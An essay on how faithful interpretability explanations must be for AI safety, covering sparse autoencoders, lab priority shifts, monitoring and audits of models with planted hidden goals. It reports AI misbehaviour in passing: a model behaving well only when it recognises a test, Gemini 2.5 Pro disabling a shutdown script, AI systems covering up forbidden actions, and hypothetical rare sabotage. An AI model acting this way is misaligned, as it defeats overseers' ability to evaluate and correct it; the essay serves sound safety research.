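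People can rely on the ideal gas law because they know where it fails. The van der Waals corrections for molecular size and attraction matter less as a fixed amount of gas expands, so an engineer can tell in advance whether the simple law will be accurate enough. Someone using an interpretability method seldom has a comparable way to predict its error. The error nodes in Anthropic's attribution graphs come fairly close, since they measure how much a description leaves out on one prompt. But they don't show what the missing part does or how large it will be on the next prompt.

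### Truth within stated limits

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) applies this reasoning to machine learning in science. It uses the term *bounded factivity* for truth within limits that researchers state and test. For example, an explanation of a model that diagnoses a disease might suggest a biological cause. Researchers can check this suggestion against other medical evidence. If it holds up, they have learned something about the disease, even if the explanation describes the model only roughly.

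In this example, evidence about the disease corrects mistakes in the explanation. Safety researchers want to know about the model itself, so they may have no comparable evidence. Oh's defence also excludes generative models (the kind behind chatbots) and any method that does no better than chance. Oh notes that Bilodeau and colleagues found that many popular methods do no better than chance, although methods designed for a particular task can be reliable.

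Oh also compares models with human experts, whose accounts of their own reasoning often don't match what they focused on. People still trust experts who have a good record. But a good record is a better reason to trust a model than to trust an explanation of it. A patient might reasonably accept a good doctor's diagnosis while doubting the doctor's account of how they reached it.

Kästner and Crook accept that partial explanations are enough for some purposes. But they argue that safety depends on predicting what a system will do in new situations, and that even many explanations of single cases aren't enough for that. In their example, the image model CLIP classified an apple as a phone after someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability tests would not have predicted this, and a heatmap highlighting the label would not have explained why CLIP relied on the label more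 than the fruit. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. An airport weapons scanner could have a similar weakness.

However, the example supports a weaker conclusion than the one Kästner and Crook draw. They want to understand how a system works as a whole, but the discovery about CLIP concerned one type of neuron. It was useful because it predicted mistakes on new inputs, even though most of the model remained unexplained.

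### Google DeepMind's change of direction

One practical way to judge if an explanation is good enough is to test whether it helps with a task that has a checkable result. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind adopted this approach in their statement of 1 December 2025. They gave several reasons for no longer trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Models had become capable enough for researchers to study safety questions that used to be hypothetical. Progress on reverse-engineering had been disappointing, in their own work and in others'. Most existing methods also worked poorly on the behaviour that now mattered most, such as large models acting as agents in complex environments.

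One of the main examples comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

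A single direction probably doesn't fully explain how Sonnet 4.5 recognises tests, but it was enough to cast doubt on the 0%. It is less clear that 8% is the right figure. Nanda and colleagues point out that the direction might also contain concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of the bad behaviour. They don't think this happened, but ruling it out would require a more faithful account of what the direction represents.

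Researchers can sometimes solve a problem without examining activations. Nanda and colleagues studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested confusion about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

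### How sparse autoencoders did on practical tasks

Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and judged them mainly by how well they reconstructed activations with few active features. They now consider this a mistake. A perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable but was unrealistic, and nobody knew how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful.

Researchers learned more from practical tasks, where many of the results were poor. Classifiers built from a few sparse autoencoder (SAE) features mostly did not work better than other classifiers on unfamiliar kinds of data, as researchers had expected they would. One partial exception was a study in which SAEs seemed better for detecting personal information, though they still did worse than other methods on English-only text. SAEs also did badly at removing knowledge from models, and they were no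 better than simpler steering methods at suppressing Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested.

SAEs were more useful when researchers didn't know what to look for. For example, they revealed that models represent whether they know facts about a particular person or thing. Nanda and colleagues conclude that SAEs are a powerful tool for discovery, but that someone who already has a concept in mind should collect examples of it and study those. They gave SAE research a lower priority because the results didn't justify the effort the field was putting into it.

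The poor results may be partly due to SAE training, which favours features that change activations a lot. Nanda and colleagues also note that larger SAEs find concepts that smaller ones leave in the reconstruction error, so at least some of the error consists of concepts researchers might want to know about.

### Anthropic's change of direction

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Its main aim used to be to understand networks fully by splitting them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year, the team has moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

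Anthropic's team wants to detect problems directly in a model's activations, partly because developers may become less able to monitor models by reading their outputs and written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

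A partial explanation may also be enough for investigating incidents. Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems, and have tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what led a model to act as it did.

*Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings* (Goel, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how partial a simplified explanation can be. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 of the study's two-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the researchers added a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer. They traced the drop to an interaction between features for detecting harm and a feature for refusal. This interaction reduced the model's attention to the correct answer. Suppressing the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93%.

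This is good evidence that the feature plays a large part in the wrong answers. It doesn't show that the description is complete, since 7% of the answers were still wrong and suppressing one feature can affect other parts of the calculation. But it is enough for an investigator who wants to know whether the model had lost access to the right answers, which it mostly hadn't.

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) also describes models at several levels of abstraction, distinguishing a small set of representations that a model can report and reason with from a much larger body of automatic processing. The team reads the small set with the J-lens, the linear method that other researchers have used to interpret neurons' outputs. An improved version, the J++ lens, fits separate maps to different clusters of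 activations but then combines them into one linear map per layer. Its creators still assume linearity, but they justify the method by its performance, showing that it more reliably reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning in their tests.

A monitor based on these representations leaves out automatic processing by design. This may be acceptable for detecting deliberate plans, if models form them in the part that the lens can read, but the monitor would be poor at detecting bad behaviour that comes from an automatic habit.

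### When nobody knows the right answer

Success on a checkable task may not carry over to cases where nobody can check the answer. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. It could score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions and still miss strategic deception.

A model that hides its aims is a particularly hard case, because a description of it can be accurate almost everywhere and still omit what matters most. Suppose a model sabotages one coding request in 100,000. A description that says it always tries to help would be right about 99.999% of requests. If researchers checked the description against 10,000 random requests, they would have about a 90% chance of seeing no sabotage. If the model recognised the test, it might not sabotage any of those requests.

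Whether a simplified explanation is good enough depends partly on what it leaves out. Nanda and colleagues think networks have some clear structure that accounts for the main features of their behaviour, along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. They are willing to ignore the tail or put limits on its effects. Hendrycks and Hiscott think risks often come from the complicated cases in that tail. Nobody has shown which view is right about hidden aims, though a consistent aim that affects many decisions would probably leave clearer traces than an odd response to a rare input.

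Critics also worry about how task scores affect research. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that methods using a model's activations have to compete with methods that don't and that need fewer resources, so the work that survives is whatever scores well, even if it adds nothing to understanding. A commenter on DeepMind's statement made a related point about basic science, that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. Nanda and colleagues agree that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though members of the team disagree about how many. They recommend setting a time limit and then testing whether any resulting insight predicts anything. This seems a reasonable check on whether a claim is true, but the two weeks they often aim for may be too short to find out whether a difficult idea will work.

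### Tests with planted flaws

Researchers can partly answer the objection about hidden aims by training a model to have a hidden goal and having people who don't know the goal try to find it, as Marks and colleagues did. Nanda and colleagues admire this study but point out that the auditors had access to a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents were obviously suspicious, so some of the successful methods amounted to a sophisticated text search. An auditor of a real model might have no such documents to find.

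More recent tests do not include this help. In the study by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, AI auditors using natural language autoencoders had no access to the training data and found a planted motive at most 15% of the time. Activation oracles also usually failed to name a model's secret word.

A low success rate matters much more when an audit finds nothing. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden aim. If an auditor would find such an aim 15% of the time and never raise a false alarm, a clean audit would lower the chance only to 8.6%. If the auditor would find it 95% of the time, a clean audit would lower the chance to about 0.6%. Ten independent attempts, each with a 15% success rate, would lower it to about 2% if they all found nothing. But repeated attempts with one tool are unlikely to be independent, since they may all miss the same things.

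The measured success rate may also be wrong for real models. Researchers usually plant a flaw with brief extra training, while a real flaw might develop gradually and affect more of the network, which could make it easier or harder to find. Nanda and colleagues consider specially built models good enough for useful projects, but warn that they can have odd properties that don't generalise. Planting many kinds of flaws in different ways would help, because a method that found nearly all of them would be less likely to depend on how researchers planted them.

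### How much faithfulness each use needs

| Use | What the description has to get right | What an omission costs |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hypotheses | Enough true leads to make checking them worthwhile | Researchers miss a lead |
| Detecting a known problem | A signal that goes with the problem on the inputs people care about | Some cases go undetected, at a rate that labelled examples can estimate |
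| Certifying that a problem is absent | Everything that could cause the problem, on any input that might occur | A dangerous model may seem safe |

An explanation needs the least faithfulness when researchers use it to suggest hypotheses that they then check by other means. The descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6 contained invented details but still led researchers to a real fault in the training data. If the descriptions had suggested a false hypothesis, the researchers would have lost only the time needed to check it.

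A detector doesn't have to explain how a problem arises, but it has to keep working when the inputs change. So the poor performance of SAE classifiers on unfamiliar data matters more here than the SAEs' reconstruction error. Knowing the mechanism can suggest which new inputs to test, as it did with CLIP.

Certifying that a model is safe requires much more than a simplified explanation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that developers struggle to rule out harmful behaviour because they don't understand models' internal mechanisms. According to Robert Wiblin's introduction to an interview with Nanda, the most ambitious hopes for understanding those mechanisms are probably dead. In the interview, Nanda says he can't see a realistic way to understand enough of a model's messy details to give the robust guarantees some people want.

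Even certification doesn't require a complete description if researchers can bound the effects of what they leave out. The ideal gas law overestimates the pressure of carbon dioxide in half a litre, so an engineer who knows this can safely use the law to choose a tank. Compact proofs provide a similar bound for small transformers that find the largest of four numbers. For a large language model, researchers usually don't know how big the errors in a description could be, or whether those errors make the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.
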